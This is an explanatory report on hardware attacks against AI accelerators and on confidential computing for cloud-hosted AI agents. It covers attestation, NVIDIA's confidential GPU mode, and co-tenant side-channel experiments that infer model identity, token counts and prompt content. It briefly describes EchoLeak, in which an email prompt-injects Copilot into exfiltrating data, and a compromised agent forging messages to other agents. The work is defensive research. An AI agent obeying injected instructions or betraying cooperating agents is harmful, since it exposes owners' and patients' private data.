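# Hardware attacks on AI accelerators and confidential computing for cloud-hosted AI agents

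## Accelerators, side channels and confidential computing: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. It plans, calls outside tools, records what it has done and continues with little or no human intervention. Companies commonly run agents on a cloud provider's servers. The language model needs an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, which is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The agent's private data (a patient's file, a company's emails, the passwords for its tools) therefore passes through hardware that the agent's owner does not control and that other customers may be using at the same time.

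An attacker can target this material at the hardware level, below the software. A side channel leaks data indirectly, for example through timing or power consumption, while a physical attack taps or disturbs the hardware itself. The main hardware defence is confidential computing, which prevents the machine's owner from reading data even while a processor works on it. It also gives a remote customer some evidence that the protection is active.

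### The path of one request

A clinic's AI agent might receive the message "Check Mr Silva's last blood test and book a follow-up if his iron is low". The message crosses the internet under TLS, the standard encryption for network traffic, so an eavesdropper learns only the size and timing of the traffic. On the server, the agent's software runs in a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share a physical one. A program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. The agent's software decrypts the message, fetches the blood test from an encrypted disk and decrypts it, then combines both with the agent's standing instructions and a list of tools. The complete prompt is now in the CPU's main memory as plain text, along with the password for the clinic's booking system. In an ordinary cloud, the provider can read that memory without restriction, according to the *Technical Position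 Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

The CPU then copies the prompt to the GPU across PCIe, the connection between the two. An ordinary server does not encrypt this link either. Reading it takes physical access and a bus analyser. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) point out in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that bus analysers are common equipment for debugging new chips. The booking password does not have to be sent to the GPU, because the agent's software can attach it later, on the CPU side. But if a developer has pasted the password into the prompt, it is copied across with the rest of the text.

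*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be in a GPU's memory as plain text before the GPU can compute on them. In normal operation, the host's administrators can read and change that memory, including the prompt, the model's weights and the unfinished answer, through an address window that the GPU opens on the PCIe side. If the model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs exchange intermediate results over a faster link, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, and that traffic is also plain text by default.

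The answer returns across PCIe to CPU memory. It contains a request to call the booking tool, so the agent's software attaches the password and sends the call over TLS to the booking system, which decrypts it and handles it under its own rules. The software adds the reply to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. One task can take dozens of rounds.

### The parts of a GPU that matter here

A GPU has many compute units working in parallel; NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, has 132. They all share the L2 cache, a fast memory that holds recently used data and is 50 MB on the H100. The GPU's own main memory is larger and slower. Reading data from the cache therefore takes less time than reading it from main memory, and a program can measure the difference.

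A GPU's main memory is one of two kinds. GDDR chips sit on the circuit board outside the GPU's package, typically in workstation cards and cheaper server cards. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), used in large data-centre GPUs, is stacked inside the same package as the GPU. Probing HBM requires opening the package, which has a high chance of destroying the silicon, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis.

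A GPU runs programs as kernels, which are functions that the CPU launches and the GPU executes. Running a language model takes many kernel launches. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, built a synthetic 36-layer model that launches about 181 kernels for each step of output. At that rate, a 200-step answer takes about 36,000 launches, unless the software bundles them together.

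A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which largely determines how long the user waits for the first token (a word or piece of a word). In decode it produces the answer one token at a time. The phases have different timing patterns, and their durations grow with the lengths of the prompt and the answer, respectively, so an observer who sees only the timing can estimate both lengths.

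The model stores two sets of intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text at every step. A model with 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers at two bytes per number, needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A 50-token question therefore takes up about 16 MB of GPU memory, while a 50,000-token agent session takes up about 16 GB, all of it derived from private text.

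### Three ways of sharing the hardware

GPUs are expensive, so providers try to keep them busy, often with work from several customers. Customers whose work runs on the same machine or accelerator are called co-tenants.

Under time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports that this is the default on NVIDIA GPUs, where a hardware scheduler gives each program a slice of time. Sharing a GPU this way is cheap, but the isolation is weak. An administrator can offer one GPU to several customers as if it were several GPUs, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that this arrangement provides no memory or fault isolation.

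NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets an administrator split one GPU into as many as seven instances that run at the same time, each with its own compute units, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory. In theory, one customer's work cannot affect another's. The instances still share some components, including the PCIe connection, which MIG's isolation guarantees do not cover.

In the third arrangement, a server has several GPUs, and each customer gets one or more whole GPUs. Customers on the same server share the host computer, its power supply and its hypervisor, but they don't share GPUs. A customer with a large model may take all eight GPUs in a server and connect them over NVLink.

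The choice matters for confidential computing because NVIDIA supports it only with whole GPUs, each assigned to a single virtual machine, according to the company's white paper of August 2025. NVIDIA also lists MIG as a confidential configuration, but Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test that configuration because the company had not yet released a driver for it. A customer who rents a cheap slice of an ordinary GPU may share the chip with several other customers, which does not happen with a whole confidential GPU.

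### How a side channel works

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information meant to stay private. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives an example from cryptography. A common method of calculating with a secret key goes through the key bit by bit, performing a doubling for every bit and then an addition if the bit is 1.

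For example, if a doubling takes 10 nanoseconds and an addition takes 6, a run with an eight-bit key takes 80 nanoseconds plus 6 for every 1 in the key. An attacker who measures 98 nanoseconds knows that the key contains exactly three 1s, which leaves 56 possible keys out of 256. An attacker who can time each step separately and sees 10, 16, 10, 10, 16, 16, 10, 10 knows that the key is 01001100. Memory protection does not fail in either case. The fix is to perform a useless addition after every 0, which makes each run take 128 nanoseconds whatever the key but slows the computation.

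Real signals are fainter. Gu, Levine and colleagues found that one kind of memory read becomes about 0.7% slower, or roughly 11 clock cycles in 1,600, when a neighbour in another MIG instance keeps launching kernels. Averaging repeated measurements makes such a small change detectable. If single measurements scatter randomly by 40 cycles, the average of 400 scatters by only 2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. A shift of 11 cycles is then easy to detect.

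Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, distinguish microarchitectural side channels, which work through shared parts of the chip such as caches, from physical ones, such as power use and electromagnetic emission. Microarchitectural attacks usually need only software on the same machine, while physical attacks need some way to measure the device. Both are passive, unlike fault attacks, which change data to corrupt a result or break a protection.

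### Protecting data in use

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption protects the first two well but leaves data in use exposed. In the clinic's request, for example, the server must decrypt the blood test before computing on it, so the key and the plain text both sit in memory that the provider controls. Other cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for an interactive agent with a large model.

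The practical substitute is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's administrators. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires that a TEE prevent outsiders from viewing the data inside it, altering that data, or altering the code. The processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it inside the chip with a key that no outside software can obtain, computes on it, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The trust boundary separates the components that the customer has to trust from the rest.

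Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected only part of a program, so developers had to split the program in two. Newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and can run existing software without changes. Intel's technology for these confidential virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still starts the machine and gives it processor time, but can read its memory only in encrypted form. A confidential GPU extends the protected boundary across PCIe, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

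| Where the data is | Ordinary server | Confidential virtual machine with H100 | Confidential virtual machine with Blackwell GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Open to the operator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link | Open | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Open to the operator | Closed to the host; sources disagree about encryption | Closed to the host and encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Open | Open | Encrypted |
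| Outside tool or database | Depends on that service | Depends on that service | Depends on that service |

Sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves HBM unprotected and that the Blackwell generation adds encryption, whereas Wang and Oswald list the H100 among the designs that encrypt GPU memory. Wang and Oswald also write that the details of this encryption are unclear, so it seems safer to assume that the H100 relies on access controls and the difficulty of opening the package, rather than encryption, to protect data in HBM. For the newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

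These protections help only customers who can tell a confidential machine from an ordinary one that the provider merely calls confidential. Remote attestation lets a distant customer check this through a report, signed by the hardware, of the code and firmware it is running. The role names used here come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document from the IETF. Before sending any patient records, the clinic (the "relying party") sends the server a fresh random number. The server's processor (the "attester") returns evidence consisting of a fingerprint of the loaded software, the processor model, the firmware version and the random number, all signed with a key that the hardware protects. A "verifier" traces the signature back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If everything matches, the clinic releases the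 key to its records. The GPU produces its own report, which the verifier must also check.

An attestation report identifies software but does not guarantee how it will behave. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at startup, so other safeguards have to cover the hours or days that follow. ANSSI observes that cloud providers often place their own startup firmware inside the confidential virtual machine, and that the report may not measure every layer.

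### Four adversaries

Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes. One is the external attacker, who controls no privileged software on the server but can send the agent malicious content and watch how it responds. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without the user doing anything. Confidential computing does not prevent this kind of attack, because the hardware is correctly running an agent that follows the attacker's instructions.

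A co-tenant runs code on the same machine, perhaps on the same GPU, but does not control the hypervisor. This attacker would naturally use side channels and read any data that the previous user's program left in GPU memory. A TEE makes it harder to read memory directly but does not close every side channel.

The operator controls the host software and the physical servers. Confidential computing exists to protect against this adversary, which may be the provider itself, a rogue employee, or an intruder who has taken over the management system. An operator can also rent a virtual machine beside the victim's and carry out any co-tenant attack. ANSSI distinguishes an administrator working through software from someone with physical access to the server. This distinction is useful because the protection promised against each differs. NVIDIA aims to stop devices that listen on the PCIe and memory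 buses but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", while ANSSI holds that hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets. All sides agree that an operator can switch the machine off.

The last class is a compromised agent that works against the agents it is supposed to cooperate with. It can plant false statements in shared memory, forge messages or misuse a task that another agent has delegated to it. Attestation can show which program the agent is running, but a genuine program still passes the check after it has taken in a malicious instruction.

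### Why an agent has more to lose than a single model call

An attacker who reads memory once learns far more from an agent than from a single model call, which exposes one prompt and one answer. An agent's context and KV cache accumulate retrieved documents, earlier conversations and tool results, often without any rule about when to delete them.

The agent also holds credentials, which can make a leak more harmful. Stealing the text of a blood test exposes only that text, but someone who steals the clinic's booking password can open other patients' appointments for as long as the password works, which can be long after the session has ended. Tool access likewise makes tampering more harmful. A corrupted answer in a chat may mislead a reader, who still has the chance to notice the error, whereas an agent can act on it by cancelling an appointment or making a payment before anyone looks.

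Long sessions help an attacker because each round through the GPU is another chance to measure, and repeated measurements make faint timing signals usable. Each tool call also sends data across the trust boundary to a service that may have no hardware protection. Forough and colleagues caution that much of the evidence on confidential AI comes from single model calls and applies only partly to an agent's memory, tools and interactions with other agents.

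## What reverse engineering shows about confidential GPUs

NVIDIA tells customers what its confidential mode protects but publishes little about how the mode works inside the GPU. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an analysis by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They released it in July 2025 and presented a later version at the MLSys conference in 2026.

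The researchers couldn't look inside the closed components, so they recorded what went in and out of them. They added logging to NVIDIA's main driver, whose source code is public. To study the closed CUDA software, which programs use to run work on the GPU, they substituted a modified encryption library and recorded which keys it used. They then compared these records with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

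### From power-on to a ready GPU

An H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip, separate from the compute units that run the model. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, from code fixed in the silicon, and verifies the signature on its own firmware. It then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. This second firmware comes bundled with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory, where the GPU reads it. An operator could alter it there, but the altered copy would fail the signature check. A third processor, SEC2, which NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential mode, starts last.

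The driver and the GPU System Processor then set up an encrypted session under SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read, and derive all further keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues count 44 of these. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. (There are eight logical copy engines, each with separate keys for two directions and two privilege levels.)

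The cipher, AES-GCM, combines the key with a 96-bit number that changes with every message, and attaches a tag that nobody can compute without the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver gets this number from its own count rather than from the message. If an operator records message 7 and sends it again when the receiver has reached message 8, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

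Confidential mode also turns on a firewall that blocks the host from a protected region covering most of the GPU's memory. The firewall also hides most of the control registers, which an administrator could otherwise use to inspect and configure the chip. To test whether the registers were hidden, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 reads (0.02%) did.

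The team's conference slides say this hides 99.78% of control registers, but the scan can't establish that. Four fifths of the addresses had returned errors in ordinary mode, so many of them may not be registers at all. It seems fairer to count only readable fields, which fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. That is a 99.7% cut, so the correction makes little difference. The bigger uncertainty is what the remaining fields do, since NVIDIA doesn't document most of them.

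The last step before use is attestation. NVIDIA fuses a secret identity into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its attestation reports. Software inside the confidential virtual machine verifies a chain of five certificates that links this key to NVIDIA, and checks with an NVIDIA service that they are all still valid. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

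The software then requests the report, which holds up to 64 measurements, and compares them with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start running programs. Attackers with physical access to a server have found ways to forge such evidence, so a passing check gives less assurance against them than against a remote intruder.

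### How a prompt reaches the GPU

The clinic's prompt now sits in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, which the GPU cannot read. The two sides therefore exchange data through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer) in shared memory. The operator can read this buffer too, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt before putting it there. A copy engine fetches the encrypted prompt across PCIe, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into the GPU's protected region. The answer takes the same route in reverse. The encryption and copying reduce performance somewhat.

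The H100 keeps data unencrypted inside its protected memory region and relies on access control to protect it. Copy engines encrypt anything they move out of the region. Once a compute unit has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from unprotected memory, which should stop a program from leaving private data where the host can read it.

NVIDIA also closes some less obvious routes. The server's remote-management controller can read only basic health information about the GPU. The debugging port is off, and so are the performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on but keeps the encryption, so a GPU in that mode can look properly protected while leaking more information. Customers should check that their production machines aren't using it.

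The analysis distinguishes six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. Their protection varies:

| What crosses or is stored | Protection on the H100 | What the operator can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, model weights and kernels (the CUDA path) | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Unknown, because the software is closed |
| Data in the GPU's protected memory | Access control | Nothing through the firewall, as far as the tests show |
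| Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Transfers handled by the GPU System Processor | Encrypted | Rough size, from timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | When a new fault occurs |
| Commands that set up memory management | Signed only | The commands, their queue and completion signals |
| Commands that wipe memory | Signed only | The commands and completion signals |

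### The weaknesses

The management commands are the best documented case. The driver and the GPU System Processor exchange them through two queues in shared memory. They encrypt the contents but leave the headers in plain text. A 129-entry table records where everything is.

An operator first has to find that table, which is easy because its first entry is the table's own address. The operator can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains its own address. The test machines had 64 GB of memory, or about 17 million pages. If the other pages contained random-looking encrypted data, the chance of a false match would be about one in a trillion.

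The operator can use the table to follow the queues and see each message's sequence number and length. For long messages, the length can identify the type of command "with high accuracy". An operator can also change the pointers that mark the next message to read or write, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the exposure by dumping the memory from the hypervisor, but they don't describe an attack that uses altered pointers to extract private data. These commands manage the GPU and don't carry prompts, so an operator who only watches them would learn about the agent's activity but not its text.

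The timing leak is coarser, but an operator could use it to tell large transfers from small ones. The team logged 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The team recommends making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. Bulk data such as prompts goes through the copy engines, so this measurement doesn't directly show that prompt lengths leak. They might still leak, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext.

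The GPU's command queues belong in protected memory, but the first commands for setting up memory management have to arrive before any protected queue exists. NVIDIA solves this by sending a fixed set of signed commands to SEC2 through unprotected memory. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 pairs of channels whose queues are inside the protected region. Later commands travel encrypted through these channels.

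An operator can tamper with that first, unprotected queue and point SEC2 to other commands, but SEC2 should reject any that have a bad signature. The authors still count this as a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the queue.

Memory wiping has a similar gap. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it, and SEC2 signals when it has finished. But SEC2 can only decrypt and verify data, not encrypt it, and has no key for protecting messages to the driver, so the completion signal is exposed and an operator can alter it. This is probably the most worrying finding for an agent, because freed memory may contain a KV cache built from a whole session. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean before it has been overwritten, though Gu and colleagues don't show that any old data becomes readable this way.

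The driver used to sign wiping commands with a key that also had another purpose. Newer versions have a dedicated key for signing them and another for encrypting them, but the encryption key is still unused. The researchers guess that NVIDIA plans to encrypt these commands later.

Reverse engineering also showed that the host can see a pointer move whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. This leak seems minor because faults are rare and the fault reports stay encrypted.

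Gu and colleagues disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They report neither a reply nor a fix.

I would be a mistake to read the list as six broken protections.

None of them exposed a prompt, an answer or a key to the researchers. The larger gap is the CUDA path, which carries the data an agent's owner cares about. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's description. But they couldn't follow the data along the whole path, and they call their account of it speculation.

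### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Several of these leaks exist because the confidential virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through shared memory. Newer hardware can avoid this. A standard called TDISP lets the virtual machine check a device and then allow it to read and write private memory directly, and a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must support the encrypted traffic.

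Direct access removes a step in which software can fail to encrypt data, but the virtual machine then has to trust the GPU with private memory. Staging buffers limit a malicious GPU to the memory that the virtual machine shares.

Blackwell hardware supports direct access, but the software has been slow to follow. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 as single-GPU configurations "with a Bounce Buffer". Gu and colleagues found from the notes for the later driver 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, in February 2026. A customer who rents a Blackwell GPU therefore shouldn't assume that it uses direct access. The H100 findings may well apply to Blackwell GPUs that still use staging buffers, although the team didn't test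 one.

Links between GPUs have improved more clearly. On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. In this mode, NVIDIA dropped encryption between the GPUs for performance and extended attestation to the switches.

Blackwell encrypts these links in hardware at close to full speed, but this feature also arrived late. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer with eight GPUs in a confidential virtual machine found that NVLink didn't appear. The customer was told that a coming release would support it, and a later post confirmed that eight B200s were working with full link encryption under driver 590. NVIDIA now lists encrypted links for up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems, and the *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software list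 added support for single-GPU and multi-GPU use of the B300.

VentureBeat reports that Rubin's rack-wide system encrypts every bus. That is the vendor's specification, and Gu and colleagues' experiments stop at the H100.

### Why the GPU needs a confidential CPU

The driver in the virtual machine takes part in the key exchange, holds the resulting keys and configures the GPU. If the operator could read the virtual machine's memory, they could copy the keys or read the prompt before encryption, and the GPU's protections would hardly matter. NVIDIA therefore requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP on AMD machines because it also protects the integrity of memory.

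This makes every flaw in the CPU's protection a flaw in the GPU's. Gu and colleagues cite many published attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Wang and Oswald find the same dependence on the CPU's protection in most GPU designs they survey. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list it among Blackwell's shortcomings in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states. They want accelerators that can shut out the host by themselves.

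In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) from Huawei and ETH Zurich built a prototype that does this. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator and treated the rest of the server, including the CPU, as hostile.

The model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a key with the accelerator. Each encrypts its material before sending it, so the host handles only ciphertext. When the host orders a run, the accelerator removes the host's access to the relevant memory and confirms the removal before decrypting anything. After the run, it encrypts the result with the data owner's key before letting the host collect it. It also overwrites the old input with zeros before restoring the host's access to that memory.

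Locking the memory isn't enough, because the host also writes the list of tasks. A hostile host could add a task that copies the model's weights into the output. The design prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs), tags of the same kind as those in AES-GCM. Suppose a model consists of three operations, B1, B2 and B3. Its owner computes

S = MAC(model key; B1, B2, B3).

The host loads the operations, and sends their memory addresses to the data owner, who returns two more tags:

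P1 = MAC(data key; addresses) and P2 = MAC(data key; S).

Before the run, the accelerator recomputes P1 from the tasks in its queue and P2 from the operations it has decrypted. If the host has added a fourth task, the queue contains four addresses and P1 doesn't match. If the host put the extra address on the list before the data owner signed it, P1 matches but P2 doesn't, because the sequence of operations is wrong.

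The overhead was small for realistic models, generally under 0.1% of running time for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but it reached 16% for a tiny model with a 50-token input. These tests processed one request at a time. Dhar and colleagues also reserve the whole accelerator for one customer, which avoids leaks like those between MIG instances. They argue that large models leave little room for sharing, since theirs filled over 90% of the accelerator's 32 GB of memory.

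Thiergart and colleagues call the approach promising, partly because checking the whole task sequence stops an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. But their security analysis is informal and excludes side channels, so their claim that physical access doesn't help a malicious provider can't cover an attacker who measures power use.

Ascend-CC protects the model's computation, but an agent also needs ordinary software to call tools, store passwords and assemble the next prompt. If that software runs on the untrusted host, the operator can read all of it. The clinic could run the software on its own computer and send only encrypted prompts to the accelerator, but every round of the task would then have to return to the clinic. An agent that runs entirely in the cloud still seems to need a confidential CPU.

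### AMD, Google and AWS

AMD supplies the CPU in the systems described so far. SEV-TIO can extend a confidential virtual machine to an accelerator, but the accelerator has to implement its own side of the protocol, so an AMD CPU doesn't by itself make an attached AMD GPU confidential. Honeycomb, one of the research designs that Dhar and colleagues compare, works with AMD's GPU programming interface. It combines SEV with a validator that analyses GPU programs before they run, and needs no new hardware.

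Google and AWS design their own accelerators and the servers around them. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its TPU accelerators inside protected enclaves. The service supports features in Google's own products, which is different from renting a confidential TPU to a clinic that wants to run its own agent. AWS hosts its Trainium accelerators on its Nitro servers, which it says give its staff no way to read customers' data. That is a promise about how the operator built the system, whereas NVIDIA designed its confidential mode on the assumption that the operator may be hostile. A customer comparing the two should ask which protections a signed hardware report covers and which require trusting the provider.

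### How far probing can go

Reverse engineering works best where a closed component exchanges data with something open. The evidence that queue headers are exposed is solid, because the researchers read them from the hypervisor, where an operator would be. The timing result is less certain because the team intercepted the transfers themselves, and an operator watching shared memory from outside might get noisier measurements.

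The firmware inside the GPU is harder to judge. An NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2, and the researchers couldn't determine which is right for the H100. They point out that both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the answer doesn't affect the security argument much. A bug in either processor would weaken that argument, but the tests had no way to look for one.

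The team tested only one GPU model, with drivers 550 and 570, so the results may also not hold for other versions. The change in key wiping shows that an update can alter the design. Customers can confirm which firmware is running but can't inspect it. NVIDIA could tell them more without opening its code by documenting the 1,042 readable fields. Gu and colleagues have called on the company to explain what those fields do and why the host needs them.

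## Experiments with an attacker who shares the accelerator

A co-tenant rents capacity on the same hardware as its neighbour and runs ordinary programs to look for traces of the neighbour's work. It needs no special access to the server. The attackers in these experiments only read and measure, though some co-tenants might try to corrupt a neighbour's data by flipping bits in memory.

The simplest trace a program leaves is data in memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit has a small, fast memory that programs use as scratch space, and these GPUs didn't clear it between programs. A second program could read what the first had left there, and the researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user of the same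 computer. The manufacturers responded with updates that clear the memory, though on AMD's GPUs administrators have to turn this on.

In a timing attack, the attacker times its own programs and infers from small delays what the victim is doing. Clearing memory doesn't stop this, because the attacker never reads the victim's data.

### Separate instances of one GPU

MIG should be the hardest form of GPU sharing to attack, because each instance has its own part of the L2 cache. In *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed that one instance of an H100 can't push another's data out of the cache, which is how most cache attacks work. But they also ran NVIDIA's profiler on an almost idle program in one instance, and it counted about 2,000 cache requests when the neighbouring instance was idle and about 43,000 when a program there was launching kernels.

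Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, which make a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. On an H100, every kernel launch triggers barriers. The researchers think a barrier sets off work in every instance's part of the cache, even though only one instance needs it. In a follow-up test that supports this explanation, a program that issued barriers directly, without launching new kernels, had the same effect on its neighbour.

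Careful operators turn the profiler off, so the attacker must detect barriers another way, by repeatedly reading its own memory and watching for the slight slowdown that a neighbour's launches cause. This requires neither administrator rights nor data shared with the victim. To measure the channel's capacity, the team had two cooperating programs communicate through it, and they reached 1.57 kilobits per second.

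Launch times are revealing because language models launch so many kernels. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small public model, launches about 19,000, compared with fewer than 1,000 other operations that trigger barriers. Each model also has its own rhythm, since its operations take different amounts of time. The team recorded 300 three-second traces from each of 20 public models and trained a classifier on them. It identified the model with an F1 score of 94.28%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found.)

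The same trace shows where prefill ends and decode begins, because decode launches kernels more densely. The length of the decode phase gives the number of tokens in the answer.

For example, suppose an attacker has run the same model and learned that decode takes 5 milliseconds plus 20 for each token. The attacker then measures the victim's decode phase at 1,207 milliseconds. That implies about (1,207 − 5) / 20 = 60.1 tokens, so the attacker guesses 60, or roughly 45 English words. If each token's time varies randomly by 0.5 milliseconds, the total for 60 tokens varies by about 4 milliseconds, and the guess is right 99% of the time. For a 1,000-token answer, the total varies by about 16 milliseconds, so the guess is exactly right less than half the time but within one token about 94% of the time.

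In the real experiment, the attacker inferred the exact length of GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt lengths were harder to infer. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill finished too quickly for the attacker to measure it well.

The attack doesn't recover any words, but input and output lengths can hint at the task, since a summary usually has a long input and a short output. Leaking token counts alone is a fairly modest loss, because anyone who watches the network may also be able to estimate output lengths from encrypted traffic, without sharing any hardware. The model's identity may be more useful to an attacker, who can prepare malicious inputs for that model.

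The length attack also works only if the victim handles one request at a time. If the model processes several together, the attacker sees a set of lengths but can't tell which answer each belongs to. Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that customers who rent a slice of a GPU usually handle one request at a time. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant but less so for an agent that sends out several subtasks at once.

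The attack worked on the newer H100 and H200, but the language-model attacks failed on the older A100 and A30 because a kernel launch doesn't trigger barriers on those GPUs. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference. Earlier attacks across MIG instances relied on other shared parts, including the PCIe connection and, on older GPUs, a cache of address translations. NVIDIA says it has closed the translation route on Hopper.

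Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test MIG together with confidential mode because they lacked a driver. Customers would most want this combination tested, since NVIDIA's white paper lists cache side channels as mitigated in its confidential design. Confidential mode turns off the performance counters, but the attack needs only a timer, and encrypting the data wouldn't obviously change how long a barrier takes. The attack may well carry over to confidential mode, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment.

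### Taking turns on one GPU

When programs take turns on a whole GPU, the length of a program's turn reveals something about its workload. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues tested three consumer GPUs (the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090) and found that each lets a program run for at most about 2 milliseconds before switching. A program with less work takes a shorter turn.

The attacker runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn. The GPU interrupts the loop, runs the victim's program and returns to finish the loop. If a 2.5-millisecond loop takes 3.2 milliseconds to finish and switching accounts for 0.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 0.5 milliseconds. The attacker repeats this thousands of times to record the victim's turns.

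Kim and colleagues used such records to tell which of 20 image-recognition models a victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40%. A random guess would be right 5% of the time. The score barely changed when the victim trained on images the attacker had never profiled. The attacker could also tell which of 200 websites the victim's browser was displaying, with about 93% accuracy. The team didn't attack a language model answering prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much turn lengths would reveal about a conversation.

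*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, September 2026) got much closer to the text itself. It exploits sparse attention, which speeds up long prompts by having the model consult only the earlier tokens in the KV cache that seem relevant to the current one. This selection depends on the meaning of the text, so the model's memory accesses do too.

Suppose the clinic's agent has a long set of standing instructions, with one passage about asthma and another about obesity. A question about asthma makes the model read the first passage more often. The GPU stores the KV cache in blocks called pages, each holding the data of several tokens. Reading a page can displace the attacker's entries from the shared L2 cache or from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that records where pages are. The attacker notices that its own memory is slower to access and infers which page the model read.

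The researchers used these signals in two attacks on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU, with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first attack infers attributes of the user's question from the prefill phase, with 90.9% accuracy on average. For the illness in a medical query, with 60 possibilities, accuracy ranged from about 80% to 99% depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. The second attack reconstructs the answer during decode, and recovered 87.3% of the tokens on average.

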